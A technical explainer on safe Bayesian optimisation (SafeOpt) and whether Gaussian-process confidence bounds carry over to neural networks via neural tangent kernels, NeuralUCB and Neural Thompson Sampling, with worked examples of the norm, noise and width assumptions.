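# Neural tangent kernels, deep kernels and Bayesian last layers: can kernel safety guarantees cover neural networks?

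## What a kernel safety guarantee assumes

Safe exploration is the problem of learning about an unknown system by experiment without running any experiment that does harm. Someone tuning a robot's controller must avoid gains that crash the robot, and someone adjusting a medical stimulator must avoid settings that hurt the patient. One well-studied mathematical approach uses a Gaussian process (GP), a statistical model that gives a prediction and a standard deviation for every possible setting. Under a few assumptions, the prediction plus or minus a computable multiple of the standard deviation gives an interval that contains the true value at every setting, after every experiment, with a probability chosen in advance. An algorithm that tries only settings whose interval contains only safe values then stays safe with at least that probability.

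Most of those assumptions concern the kernel, a formula written in advance that describes how closely the values at two settings are related. A neural network learns its own version of that formula from data. This makes networks useful on images and other inputs for which nobody can write a good kernel by hand, but it also means the guarantee does not automatically apply to networks. How much of it still applies depends on its exact assumptions.

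### The task

In *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015) formulated the safe optimization problem that later work on their algorithm, SafeOpt, still uses. In round t the algorithm picks an input x_t from a set D and receives a noisy measurement y_t = f(x_t) + ε_t of an unknown function f. It looks for an input with a high value, but f(x_t) must be at least a threshold h in every round, including the first. In one of their applications, the inputs were electrode configurations for stimulating an injured spinal cord, where a bad configuration is often painful.

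In that version, one function measures both performance and safety. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig, 2016) separates the two and allows several safety functions, such as the smallest distance between a robot and an obstacle along its path.

If f could be any function, the task would be impossible, because a measurement at one input would give no information about f at other inputs. To start, the user supplies a seed set of a few inputs already known to be safe (a poor but stable controller, for example) and a kernel that relates the values of f at neighbouring inputs.

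### Kernel, mean and standard deviation

A kernel k(x, x′) takes two inputs and returns a number that measures how strongly f(x) and f(x′) are related in the model. The most common is the squared exponential kernel, exp(−s²/2ℓ²), where s is the distance between the inputs and ℓ is a length scale that the user sets. With ℓ = 0.2, two inputs 0.1 apart have a kernel value of 0.88, so the model predicts nearly the same function value at both. At a distance of 0.6, the kernel value is 0.01, so the two function values are almost unrelated in the model.

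GP regression turns the kernel and t measurements into a mean μ and a standard deviation σ at every input:

μ_t(x) = k_t(x)ᵀ (K_t + λI)⁻¹ y

σ_t²(x) = k(x, x) − k_t(x)ᵀ (K_t + λI)⁻¹ k_t(x)

Here y is the list of measurements, K_t is the matrix of kernel values between all pairs of measured inputs, k_t(x) is the list of kernel values between x and each measured input, and λ is the noise variance that the model assumes. Suppose we have one measurement, y = 1, with ℓ = 0.2 and λ = 0.01. At the measured input, the mean is 0.99 and the standard deviation is 0.10. At a distance of 0.1 from that input, the mean is 0.87 and the standard deviation is 0.48. At a distance of 0.6, the mean is 0.01 and the standard deviation is 1.00, the same as before any data.

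With the kernel and λ fixed, the standard deviation σ depends only on where the algorithm measured, not on the measured values y. A surprising value therefore changes the mean but has no effect on σ. If the kernel overstates how far from a measured point the measurement is informative, σ is too small, and data that contradict the predictions will not increase it.

### The function space and its norm

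Every kernel defines a set of functions called its reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS). The simplest members are weighted sums of kernel bumps, f(x) = Σ α_i k(x, x_i), and the rest are limits of such sums. Each member has a norm. For a finite sum, it is the square root of Σ_i Σ_j α_i α_j k(x_i, x_j). For example, if k(x, x) = 1, a single bump of height 2 has norm 2.

The norm measures how irregular a function is relative to the kernel. With ℓ = 0.2 again, the smallest possible norm for a function that falls from 1 at one input to −1 at another is 1.42 if the inputs are 0.6 apart and 4.13 if they are 0.1 apart. An upper limit on the norm therefore limits how suddenly f can change. For example, the values of a function with norm at most 2 cannot differ by more than 0.97 between two inputs 0.1 apart. The norm also depends on ℓ, and with ℓ = 0.4 the smallest possible norm for the same fall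 over a distance of 0.6 rises to 1.72.

*Gaussian Processes and Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces* (Kanagawa, Hennig and colleagues, 2025) shows that with noise-free data, the GP's standard deviation σ(x) equals the largest error its mean can make at x when f is any RKHS function of norm at most 1. If the norm is at most B, the largest error is Bσ(x). This is a worst case over a set of functions and involves no randomness, so a GP's standard deviation can support a guarantee about one fixed function that was not drawn from a GP.

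### The confidence bound

Real measurements carry noise, and an allowance for noise is the other half of the bound. The version that most analyses of SafeOpt rely on comes from Chowdhury and Gopalan (2017), in *On Kernelized Multi-armed Bandits*. With probability at least 1 − δ, for all inputs x in D and all rounds t ≥ 1 at once,

|μ_{t−1}(x) − f(x)| ≤ β_t σ_{t−1}(x), where β_t = B + R√(2(γ_{t−1} + 1 + ln(1/δ))).

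The user supplies B, an upper limit on the RKHS norm of f. R describes the size of the noise, δ is the failure probability the user will accept, β is the confidence multiplier, and γ is the maximum information gain. *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting* (Srinivas, Kakade and colleagues, 2009) defines the information gain of a set of measured inputs as ½ ln det(I + K/λ), with the noise variance σ² in place of λ. γ_t is the largest information gain that any t inputs in D can reach. With λ = 1, one measurement has an information gain of 0.35. Two measurements far apart have a gain of 0.69, but two at the same input have a gain of only 0.55, because the second partly repeats the first.

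The proof splits the error into two parts. The first would remain even if the measurements were perfect, and it is at most Bσ(x), as above. The second is the effect of noise on the mean. Chowdhury and Gopalan bound it with a concentration inequality (a limit on how large the accumulated noise is likely to be) that depends on the log-determinant, and this gives the square root. The function f is fixed, so the probability δ refers only to the noise. The GP is used only to compute μ and σ, and the proof doesn't assume that f was drawn from it.

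It is important for safety that the bound holds for all inputs and rounds together, because the algorithm uses the intervals to choose its next input and favours inputs with a high lower limit. Intervals with 95 per cent coverage at each input separately would fail more than 5 per cent of the time on inputs chosen this way.

How fast β grows depends on the kernel. After T rounds with d-dimensional inputs, γ is of order (ln T)^(d+1) for the squared exponential kernel and d ln T for a linear kernel, while the known bound for the rougher Matérn kernels is a power of T. According to *On Information Gain and Regret Bounds in Gaussian Process Bandits* (2020), a guarantee on an optimiser's cumulative losses is incomplete without a bound on γ for the kernel in use, and this bound is hard to derive. The exact maximum is also hard to compute, but Srinivas and colleagues show that a greedy choice of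 inputs reaches at least 63 per cent of it, so dividing the greedy value by 0.63 gives an upper bound on γ.

The theorem has a condition that is easy to overlook: the user must compute μ and σ with λ = 1 + 2/T, however small the true noise is. Reed, Laurenti and Lahijanian (2024), in *Error Bounds For Gaussian Process Regression Under Bounded Support Noise*, point out that this inflates σ considerably. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, recover from an older doctoral thesis a bound that allows any positive λ and uses the inputs actually measured in place of the maximum:

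β_t = B + (R/√λ) √(ln det(I + K_t/λ) + 2 ln(1/δ)).

For example, suppose B = 2, R = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, and an input has been measured once. At that input, Chowdhury and Gopalan's bound gives β = 2.29 and σ = 0.71, so the interval extends about 1.6 to either side of the mean. The other formula with λ = 0.01 more than doubles β, to 5.26, but σ falls to 0.10 and the interval extends only 0.52. A β calculated for one noise setting therefore gives no guarantee when applied to a σ calculated for another.

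### The SafeOpt rule

Given a valid interval, the safety rule takes one line. An input x belongs to the safe set, and the algorithm may try it, if

μ_{t−1}(x) − β_t σ_{t−1}(x) ≥ h.

Sui and colleagues started with a slightly different rule. They took the lower limit at an input already known to be safe and subtracted the most that f could fall on the way to x, using a known limit L on the slope of f (a Lipschitz constant). They noted that the lower limit at x itself could be used instead. In *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015), Berkenkamp and colleagues replace the slope limit with the GP's prediction and prove that this version stays safe. With probability at least 1 − δ, every interval contains the true value of f, so every input whose lower limit clears the threshold is safe. The seed set ensures that there is always an input to try.

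Let B = 2, R = 0.1, γ = 5 and δ = 0.05. Then ln(1/δ) is about 3.0, the square root is 4.24, and β = 2 + 0.42 = 2.42. For an input with mean 0.2 and standard deviation 0.2, the lower limit is 0.2 − 2.42 × 0.2 = −0.28. This is below the threshold of 0, so the algorithm rejects the input. If a different model gives the same mean but understates the standard deviation as 0.05, the lower limit becomes 0.2 − 2.42 × 0.05 = 0.08, and the algorithm certifies an input that may well be unsafe.

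With λ near 1, about 24 repeated measurements at the same input reduce σ there from 1 to 0.2, and about 400 reduce it to 0.05. If σ should be 0.2, a model that reports 0.05 is therefore as confident as if it had about 375 more measurements than it does. The opposite error, a σ that is too large, only slows the algorithm.

### The premises

The guarantee rests on five premises:

1. Fixed kernel: the user settles the kernel, including its length scale, before seeing the data to which the bound applies.
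2. Membership: f lies in the RKHS of that kernel.
3. Known norm bound: the user has a number B that is at least the norm of f.
4. Sub-Gaussian noise: given everything that happened before, each noise term has mean zero and tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation R, and R is known.
5. Computed multiplier: β comes out of the formula and is not a setting to tune.

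The noise premise is the mildest. Any zero-mean noise between −R and R satisfies it, and most physical sensors have a limited range. When the noise has a known bound and doesn't depend on the choice of inputs, Reed and colleagues prove tighter intervals that allow the model's noise setting to be chosen freely, but these intervals still require membership and B.

The theorem requires a fixed kernel, but that kernel can be fitted freely to earlier data. In one experiment, Chowdhury and Gopalan estimated a kernel for 54 temperature sensors from five days of readings, then ran their algorithms on the following two days. The theorem does not cover a kernel that keeps adapting to the measurements it is used to model, and Chowdhury and Gopalan list that case as a question for later work. Berkenkamp and colleagues followed this restriction when they tuned a quadrotor. They did not refit the length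 scale by maximum likelihood as measurements arrived, as is common practice, because the resulting interval would no longer be guaranteed to contain the true function.

Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, consider it a weak assumption in general that f belongs to the RKHS, since the RKHS of many common kernels contains a function within any chosen distance ε of any continuous f. Fiedler and colleagues answer that this is much weaker than containing f itself, and that f can lie outside the RKHS even when the kernel family is right, if the length scale is wrong. Their argument is stronger. If f lies outside the space, the norms of its approximations grow without limit as ε shrinks, so replacing f with a closer approximation requires a larger B.

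Believing that f looks like a typical random draw from the GP does not give a modeller a bound B on its RKHS norm either. Kanagawa and colleagues recall that when the RKHS is infinite-dimensional, as it is for the squared exponential kernel on a continuous range of inputs, such a draw lies outside it with probability one. Srinivas and colleagues treat random draws separately, with a multiplier that does not contain B, but f must then be a draw from exactly the GP in the model. SafeOpt avoids the membership problem by working on a finite set D, where, as Sui and colleagues remark, the RKHS of a sufficiently rich kernel contains every function. The norm of f is still unknown, however.

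The norm bound B is the hardest premise to meet. In the worked example, B supplies 2 of the 2.42 in β, while doubling the information gain from 5 to 10 would add only about 0.1. Yet B is the quantity users know least about. Fiedler and colleagues reviewed the known mathematical expressions for the RKHS norm and found none that turns an engineer's knowledge of a system into a number. Reed and colleagues are more hopeful and cite techniques for conservative upper limits. But if B is set too conservatively, exploration may never leave the seed set. With B = 10, β is 10.42, and at σ = 0.2 the mean would have to clear the threshold by 2.08 before the algorithm accepted the input.

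Tokmak and colleagues instead estimate B from the measurements. They generate many random RKHS functions that pass near the data, compute their norms and use one of the largest as the estimate. To prove that this estimate exceeds the true norm with high probability, they assume that the norm of f comes from the same distribution as the norms of the random functions. This is a milder assumption than an arbitrary value for B, but it is no easier to check.

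Better proofs keep making the multiplier β less conservative. Flynn and Reeb (2024), in *Tighter Confidence Bounds for Sequential Kernel Regression*, take the highest and lowest values at x among all functions that have norm at most B and pass close enough to the measurements. They prove that the resulting intervals are always tighter than Chowdhury and Gopalan's. In practice, many implementations have set β by hand to 2, 3 or 4, which voids the guarantee and does lead to violations. Tighter intervals remove some of the reason to do this, but they still require the same fixed kernel, the same membership assumption and the same B.

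### Why anyone wants learned features

Researchers add neural networks despite these demanding premises because standard kernels quickly stop being useful as the number of dimensions grows. Berkenkamp and colleagues observe that Bayesian optimisation, the wider family that includes SafeOpt, is typically applied to low-dimensional problems, and their own linear controller had two parameters. A legged robot has dozens of state variables, and a camera delivers thousands of numbers per frame.

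The squared exponential and Matérn kernels are stationary, so they depend only on the difference between two inputs, and in their simplest form only on the length of that difference. Suppose the input is a greyscale image of 100 by 100 pixels with brightness between 0 and 1. Brightening every pixel by 0.01 moves the image a distance of 1 in pixel space. Changing a patch of 5 by 5 pixels by 0.2, enough for a small obstacle to appear, also moves it a distance of 1. The kernel therefore returns the same value for both changes, whatever the length scale. Either the original image provides little information about safety in the slightly brighter scene, or the model assumes that the obstacle makes little difference to safety.

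The remedy is a feature map φ, a function that turns the raw input into a shorter vector, so that inputs with nearby vectors tend to have similar outcomes on the task. Sui and colleagues used a simple one in 2015 to recommend films without suggesting any that a user would dislike. They described each of 1,682 films by 20 numbers extracted from the ratings of a separate group of users, and ran SafeOpt with a linear kernel on those numbers. Because these features were learned before the new user rated anything, the fixed-kernel assumption still held. A neural network can supply far richer features, but they usually keep changing as measurements come in.

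Three constructions combine kernels with neural networks in an attempt to keep the kernel's guarantee. The neural tangent kernel compares two inputs using the gradients of the network's output with respect to its parameters, and it becomes a fixed kernel as the network's width goes to infinity. A deep kernel applies a standard kernel, such as the squared exponential, to the features that a network computes. A Bayesian last layer treats the network's features as fixed and models uncertainty only in the output weights that combine them.

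## The neural tangent kernel and the confidence bound it gives a trained network

Training a neural network changes thousands or millions of parameters at once and does not resemble the GP formulas for μ and σ. But in a very wide network, each parameter moves so little that a fixed kernel describes the result. *Neural Tangent Kernel* (Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler, 2018) derived this kernel, and later papers used it to put confidence intervals around a trained network's predictions.

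### From gradients to a kernel

Let f(x; θ) be the output of a network with parameters θ, and let h (no longer the safety threshold) be the unknown function that the network should learn. Training starts from random parameters θ₀. As long as θ stays close to θ₀, a first-order expansion describes the network well:

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + g(x)ᵀ(θ − θ₀)

Here g(x) is the gradient of the output with respect to the parameters at θ₀. The approximation is linear in θ but still non-linear in x, so it is a linear model on a feature map, and the feature map is g, with one entry per parameter. Like any linear model on features, it has a kernel, the inner product of the features at two inputs:

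k̂(x, x′) = g(x)ᵀ g(x′)

The neural tangent kernel (NTK) of a finite network, k̂(x, x′), measures how much a training step at input x affects the prediction at input x′. If the network's output at x is too low by e, a gradient step of size η at x raises the output at x′ by about η · e · k̂(x, x′).

A network with two layers of weights is small enough to work through by hand. It has m hidden units, and each applies the rectified linear function (ReLU), which replaces negative numbers with zero:

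f(x; θ) = √(2/m) Σ_j a_j max(0, w_jᵀx)

All the weights start as independent standard normal numbers. The gradient with respect to the output weight a_j is √(2/m) max(0, w_jᵀx). With respect to the hidden weights w_j it is √(2/m) a_j x if w_jᵀx is positive, and zero otherwise. Multiplying the gradients at x and x′ entry by entry and adding up gives

k̂(x, x′) = (2/m) Σ_j max(0, w_jᵀx) max(0, w_jᵀx′) + xᵀx′ · (2/m) Σ_j a_j² 1_j

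where 1_j is 1 if unit j is active at both inputs and 0 otherwise.

Both sums are averages over m independent random units, so they settle down as m grows. At x = x′, for an input of length 1, k̂ has mean 2 and standard deviation √(12/m), which is 0.35 at width 100 and 0.035 at width 10,000. In the limit the randomness disappears. For two inputs of length 1 with inner product u = xᵀx′, the limit is a formula that Salgia, Vakili and Zhao (2022), in *Provably and Practically Efficient Neural Contextual Bandits*, use as their example:

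k(x, x′) = (1/π)[u(π − arccos u) + √(1 − u²)] + (u/π)(π − arccos u)

The first part comes from the output weights and the second from the hidden weights. For two inputs at an angle of 60 degrees, u = 0.5, the first part is 0.61, the second is 0.33, and k = 0.94. The value of k is 2 for an input with itself, 1.92 at 10 degrees and 0.32 at 90 degrees. Suppose a GP with this kernel has one measurement, y = 1, and λ = 0.01. At an input 60 degrees away, its mean is 0.47, and the measurement lowers its standard deviation only from 1.41 to 1.25.

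The formula has no length scale to set. For deeper networks, Jacot and colleagues build the kernel layer by layer. At each new layer, they multiply the previous kernel by a factor that depends on the slopes of the activation function, then add the covariance of the new layer's activations. They show that the limiting kernel depends only on the depth, the activation function and the variance of the initial parameters.

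### Why training becomes kernel regression

All of this describes the network before training. The kernel would be of little use if it changed during training, as it does in a narrow network.

In a wide network the change is small because training spreads the movement over many parameters. In the two-layer example the gradient at x has a length of about √2, so raising the output at x by 1 requires the parameters to move a total distance of about 0.71, whatever the width. With ten-dimensional inputs and 1,000 hidden units, there are 11,000 parameters, and a typical one moves by only 0.007 from a starting size of about 1. The gradients therefore barely change, and neither does the kernel, which is called lazy training. Jacot and colleagues prove that the kernel stays constant in the infinite-width limit. In their experiments with finite networks, the kernel had visibly grown after 200 training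 steps at width 500 but had hardly changed at width 10,000.

With a constant kernel, the course of training has a simple description. Arora, Du and colleagues (2019), in *On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net*, write u for the list of the network's outputs on its training inputs and y for the list of targets. Gradient descent on the squared error with very small steps then follows

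du/dt = −H(u − y)

where H is the matrix of kernel values between training inputs. The error u − y shrinks exponentially, at a different rate along each eigenvector of H. Suppose there are two training inputs 10 degrees apart. H has the eigenvalues 3.92, for errors that are the same at both inputs, and 0.085, for errors that are opposite. The network therefore learns the average of the two values 46 times as fast as their difference. With an eigenvalue of zero, part of the error would never shrink at all, which is why theorems in this area usually require the smallest eigenvalue of H to be at least some positive λ₀.

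If training runs to the end and the network's output was zero at the start, the prediction at a new input x is

f(x) = k(x)ᵀ H⁻¹ y

where k(x) lists the kernel values between x and the training inputs. This is the GP mean with the noise setting λ equal to zero. Arora and colleagues proved that a fully trained ReLU network of finite but sufficient width comes within any chosen ε of this prediction. Their guarantee holds with probability 1 − δ over the random initial parameters, for one test input at a time, and a union bound extends it to any finite list of inputs.

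With λ = 0 the network reproduces every measurement exactly, noise included. To allow for noise, one adds a penalty (λ/2)‖θ − θ₀‖² to the training loss, which pulls the parameters back towards their initial values. In the linear approximation the best parameters then have a closed form. Let G be the matrix whose rows are the gradients at the measured inputs. The minimiser is θ − θ₀ = Gᵀ(GGᵀ + λI)⁻¹ y, and since GGᵀ is the kernel matrix K, the prediction becomes

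f(x) = k(x)ᵀ (K + λI)⁻¹ y

This is kernel ridge regression, and it equals the GP mean μ exactly. *Generalized Leverage Score Sampling for Neural Networks* (2020) extended the equivalence to training with a regularisation term. Several other papers assumed that a regularised network stays close to its linear approximation. Calvo-Ordoñez, Plenk and colleagues (2025) proved this for smooth activation functions in *A Gaussian Process View on Observation Noise and Initialization*. They showed that the gap stays of order 1/√m throughout training, up to logarithmic factors. When λ is positive, their proof does not need λ₀ to be positive.

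Training supplies only the mean, however. Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues point out that the spread of predictions across an ensemble of networks trained from different random starts is not the GP's posterior covariance, even at infinite width. An algorithm that needs σ has to compute it from the gradients.

### NeuralUCB and Neural Thompson Sampling

*Neural Contextual Bandits with UCB-based Exploration* (Zhou, Li and Gu, 2020) turned these results into an algorithm for contextual bandits. In each of T rounds, the learner sees K possible actions, each described by a vector, picks one and receives a noisy reward. The learner tries to keep its regret low, where regret is the total reward lost by not always picking the best action. The problem has no safety constraint, but the algorithm needs the same three quantities as SafeOpt: a prediction, a standard deviation and a multiplier.

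Their algorithm, NeuralUCB, starts with a matrix Z = λI, which has one row and one column per network parameter. Each round then has four steps:

1. For each action x, compute the network's prediction f(x; θ) and the gradient g(x; θ) at the current parameters.
2. Score the action by f(x; θ) + β √(g(x; θ)ᵀ Z⁻¹ g(x; θ)/m), and play the action with the highest score.
3. Add g gᵀ/m for the chosen action to Z.
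4. Go back to θ₀ and retrain the network on all rewards so far, with the penalty on the distance from θ₀.

(Zhou and colleagues write γ for the multiplier. The division by m compensates for the way they scale the network.)

Z records which directions in gradient space the past actions have covered. The square root is small when the gradient of a new action points along directions that past actions have covered many times, and large when it points in a new direction. When the gradients stay fixed at θ₀, a standard matrix identity shows that the square root equals σ/√λ, where σ is the GP standard deviation for the kernel k̂.

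The multiplier is familiar too. It contains several corrections for finite width and unfinished training. Without them it reduces to

β = √λ S + ν √(ln(det Z/det λI) + 2 ln(1/δ))

where S bounds the norm of the reward function and ν is the size of the noise. Multiplied by σ/√λ, this gives exactly the interval that Fiedler and colleagues recovered for kernels, with S in place of B and ν in place of R. NeuralUCB adds the uncertainty to the prediction because it looks for high rewards. A safe algorithm would subtract it.

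NeuralUCB's one real difference from a kernel method is that it takes its gradients at the current parameters. Its feature map therefore changes a little in every round, and the proof needs a very wide network to keep that change negligible. Zhou and colleagues also describe a variant, NeuralUCB₀, that keeps the gradients at θ₀, which makes it a plain kernel algorithm with a finite-width NTK. In their experiments NeuralUCB had lower regret than this variant, but the conditions were far from those of the proof. The networks had 20 or 100 hidden units, and the multiplier was a constant chosen by grid search. *On the Disconnect Between Theory and Practice of Neural Networks* (Wenger, Dangel and Kristiadi, 2023) reports that with the multiplier from the theory, NeuralUCB often did no better than random choice.

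*Neural Thompson Sampling*, by Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2020), keeps the network, the penalty and the gradient matrix but replaces each action's score with a reward drawn at random from a normal distribution. The distribution is centred on the network's prediction, with a standard deviation proportional to the one above, and the algorithm plays the action with the highest draw. Draws for uncertain actions vary more, so these actions are sometimes played even when their predicted reward is lower. The algorithm draws one number per action instead of sampling the network's parameters, which may number in the millions. The uncertainty still covers the parameters of all layers, whereas NeuralLinear, an earlier Thompson sampling method for networks, considered only the last layer.

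A random draw cannot replace a lower confidence limit. In the earlier SafeOpt example, the input has mean 0.2, standard deviation 0.2 and β = 2.42, so SafeOpt rejects it because its lower limit is −0.28. A draw with standard deviation 2.42 × 0.2 would land above the threshold of zero about two times in three. However, the proof for Neural Thompson Sampling does contain a proper confidence interval. With high probability, the true reward differs from the prediction by at most a multiple of σ plus an error due to the network's finite width, in every round.

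### The Salgia, Vakili and Zhao theorem

Salgia and colleagues state such an interval as a theorem in its own right, for a whole family of activation functions: max(0, z) raised to any whole power s, with ReLU as the case s = 1. The network has L hidden layers of width m and has trained on t measurements for J steps of size η. They fix the gradients at the initial parameters W₀ and define

σ̂_t²(x) = g(x)ᵀ V_t⁻¹ g(x), where V_t = λI + Σ_i g(x_i) g(x_i)ᵀ.

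Under conditions listed below, with probability at least 1 − δ,

|h(x) − f(x; W_t)| ≤ C t/(λm) + β_t σ̂_t(x)

β_t = S + 2ν√(ln(1/δ)) + C′ t (1 − ηλ)^(J/2) √(t/λ) + C″ √(t³/(λm))

Here W_t are the trained parameters, S is the norm of h in the RKHS of the NTK, and C, C′ and C″ are constants that depend only on s and L.

The proof goes from h to the trained network in three steps, each of which adds an error. It first compares h with the exact solution of kernel ridge regression on the gradient features, then that solution with the linear model at the parameters that training reached, and finally that linear model with the network.

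The first step gives S and the noise term, which appear in every kernel bound. S covers the error that would remain with noise-free measurements. Its exact contribution is √λ S, because σ̂ is σ/√λ, and this is at most S when λ ≤ 1. The noise term limits how far noise can shift the prediction. With S = 2, ν = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the two terms add up to 2 + 0.35 = 2.35, close to the 2.42 in the earlier example.

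The noise term contains no information gain, but it is the tail bound for a single weighted sum of noise terms, so it holds for only one input and one round at a time. A safe algorithm needs the interval to hold for all inputs and rounds together. With 1,000 candidate inputs and 100 rounds, a union bound divides δ by 100,000, which raises the noise term from 0.35 to 0.76, a tolerable increase. Leaving out the information gain also requires a condition on how the inputs were chosen, which is harder to meet.

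The third part of β accounts for unfinished optimisation. Ridge regression has an exact solution, but gradient descent only approaches it, and the remaining distance shrinks by a constant factor per step. The number of steps needed depends on λ and η. For t = 100, λ = 0.5, η = 0.01 and C′ = 1, about 4,700 steps reduce this term to 0.01. After 200 steps, the number Salgia and colleagues used in their synthetic experiments, it would still be above 800.

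The fourth part of the bound accounts for the network's finite width, which lets the gradients drift slightly during training. The effect grows with the number of measurements t, so the width m must grow eightfold each time t doubles to keep this term constant.

The error C t/(λm) also comes from finite width, but it isn't part of β and doesn't shrink when σ̂ does. The safety rule would therefore have to subtract it from the lower limit even at an input the algorithm has measured many times.

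The paper's appendix proves somewhat less than the full theorem. The proof's errors from finite width shrink like m^(−1/6), so making them ten times smaller takes a network a million times as wide. The theorem is stated for every x on the sphere, but the proof covers only the finite set of action vectors that can arise during the T rounds. This second limitation matters little for an algorithm like SafeOpt, which works on a finite set anyway.

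The theorem has these conditions:

- Every input lies on the unit sphere. Scaling inputs to length 1 achieves this but erases differences in length, so a dose of 1 and a dose of 2 would become the same input. Appending a constant coordinate before scaling avoids the problem.
- The function h belongs to the RKHS of the NTK and takes values between 0 and 1.
- The noise is sub-Gaussian with a known size ν.
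- The NTK matrix of all K actions in all T rounds has a smallest eigenvalue of at least λ₀ > 0. Taken literally, this fails as soon as the same input appears twice, which always happens in SafeOpt, where the candidates stay the same from round to round. A version for safe exploration would have to count each distinct input once.
- The measured inputs are independent of the noise. An algorithm that picks its next input in response to earlier measurements, as SafeOpt does, breaks this condition. The multiplier in NeuralUCB allows such choices, and pays for them with the log-determinant.
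- The network's output is zero before training, and training uses small steps and many of them.
- The width exceeds some polynomial in T, K, 1/λ, 1/λ₀ and the other quantities.

Zhou and colleagues get the zero output by building the network from two halves that are identical except that their output weights have opposite signs. Both halves receive the same input, so their outputs cancel exactly until training breaks the symmetry.

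### What the NTK supplies and what it leaves open

The NTK fully satisfies one of the five premises of the kernel guarantee, that the kernel is fixed. The user chooses the depth, the activation function and the initial variance before seeing any data, and these choices determine the limiting kernel. Salgia and colleagues also evaluate the gradients in σ̂ at W₀, so σ̂ depends only on where the algorithm has measured, as in a GP. But a fixed kernel cannot learn features from the data, which was the reason for using a network.

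The noise assumption is the same as before. The multiplier can only be partly computed, because the theorem gives a formula for β but no values for C, C′ and C″. A user can ignore these terms when the network is wide enough and has trained for long enough, but the theorem gives no threshold for either width or training time.

The bound still assumes that the target function is in the RKHS, and the RKHS of the two-layer ReLU kernel excludes some ordinary functions. In the formula above, k(x, x′) − k(x, −x′) = 2xᵀx′. So as a function of x, the kernel is a linear function plus an even one, meaning one with the same value at x and −x. Sums and limits of such functions have the same form, so every member of the RKHS does too. A cubic such as h(x) = (aᵀx)³ does not have this form, and widening the network doesn't change that. The constant coordinate helps here too, because it confines the inputs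 to one half of the sphere, where x and −x never both occur. The six synthetic test functions used by Zhou and colleagues and by Salgia and colleagues are all even, so they could not reveal this problem.

Zhou and colleagues say they assume only that the reward function is bounded. On a finite set of inputs, that is enough to ensure the function belongs to the kernel's function space if the kernel matrix H has no zero eigenvalue, because some combination of the gradient features then matches any list of values exactly. But NeuralUCB also needs a number S that is at least √(2hᵀH⁻¹h), where h is the list of true rewards for all the actions. The user cannot compute S from these rewards in advance, because the algorithm is supposed to learn them.

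S can also be large. For a function that falls from 1 to −1 between two inputs, the smallest possible norm with the two-layer kernel is 1.38 if the inputs are 60 degrees apart and 4.86 if they are 10 degrees apart. A sharp boundary between safe and unsafe inputs therefore requires a large S, just as it required a large B with the squared exponential kernel.

The norm is easy to misjudge, even for a function with a simple formula. Salgia and colleagues set S to 4 in their synthetic experiments. One of their test functions is 4(aᵀx)² on the unit sphere in ten dimensions, where a is a unit vector. Expanding the two-layer ReLU kernel in powers of xᵀx′ gives this function a norm of about 5.3. An S that is too small can at most reduce the reward in a bandit experiment, but in safe exploration it would make every interval narrower than the theorem allows.

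## How wide the network must be, and what lazy training gives up

The neural confidence bounds hold only for a sufficiently wide network. The theorems usually require m ≥ poly(T, K, L, 1/λ, 1/λ₀, log(1/δ)), which means the width m must be at least some polynomial in the number of rounds T, the number of actions K, the number of weight layers L and the other quantities. The exponents are so high that no network in practical use is nearly wide enough. A network that did meet the condition would have another problem, because its features would still be the random ones it started with.

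### The width conditions in numbers

The NeuralUCB proof by Zhou and colleagues uses the width for two purposes. Before training, the kernel of the finite network must be close to its infinite-width limit, which requires

m ≥ C T⁴K⁴L⁶ ln(T²K²L/δ) / λ₀⁴.

During training, the gradients must stay nearly constant, which requires

m ≥ C T⁷L²¹(ln m)³ / λ⁷.

The lemmas give no values for the constants C. If they are all 1, a short run with T = 100, K = 4, a two-layer network, λ = 1, λ₀ = 0.1 and δ = 0.05 needs a width of about 3 × 10¹⁷ to meet the condition on the starting kernel and about 4 × 10²⁵ to meet the condition on the gradients. Doubling the number of rounds multiplies the gradient requirement by more than 100, and adding a third layer multiplies it by several thousand. Zhou and colleagues used T = 10,000 in their synthetic experiments, which puts the gradient requirement near 10⁴⁰. Their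 networks had 20 hidden units, and they remark that the theoretical width is probably not tight.

The dependence on λ₀ is most demanding when candidate inputs lie close together, as they do on the fine grids that SafeOpt searches. With the two-layer kernel, λ₀ is 0.085 for two inputs 10 degrees apart and 0.006 for two inputs 1 degree apart. Since the required width grows with 1/λ₀⁴, the closer pair requires a network more than 40,000 times as wide.

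The same proof bounds the distance between the trained parameters and their starting values by 2√(t/(mλ)). At width 20, after 10,000 rounds with λ = 1, this bound is 45, while the starting parameter vector has length about 6.5. So at that width the proof does not rule out that training has moved the network far from its linear approximation. *Linear and Neural Dueling Bandits with Delayed Feedback* (2026) still relies on this bound.

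Later theorems have not brought the required width down. The condition that Zhang and colleagues state for Neural Thompson Sampling requires a width of about 10³⁹ for the short run above. They call the condition a high-degree polynomial, report good performance at width 100 and attribute the gap to the limits of current NTK theory. The width condition in *Neural Logistic Bandits* (2025) includes a term in T¹⁶L²⁷. *Neural Contextual Bandits with Deep Representation and Shallow Exploration* (2020) needs m ≥ T³ for regret of order √T, even though its algorithm explores with only the last layer.

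*Verifying and Strengthening Neural Tangent Kernel Theory* (2026) presents a version of the theory for a two-layer network, checked in the proof language Lean. It reduces the width required by one step of the argument by a factor of 36 to 121 on the test problems. The complete theorem still requires 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ neurons on small examples because of its condition on how far the weights drift, not because of careless proof-writing.

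*Action-Centered Causal Bandits for Budget-Constrained Promotion Targeting* (2026) instead assumes error tolerances for finite width and unfinished training in its theorem. One of them adds 2ε√t to the multiplier, where ε is the error from using a finite network's starting features. With ε = 0.01 and t = 10,000, this adds 2, as much as the norm bound B in the earlier examples. The assumption is explicit, but someone still has to establish ε for the network in use.

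### The information gain of the NTK

An infinitely wide network would satisfy every width condition, and one can use it directly by making the NTK the kernel of a GP. *Neural Contextual Bandits without Regret* (Kassraie and Krause, 2022) analyses this case and finds a difficulty that more width cannot remove. For a fully connected ReLU network with inputs on the unit sphere in d dimensions, it proves that the maximum information gain γ_T is at most of order T^((d−1)/d), up to logarithmic factors.

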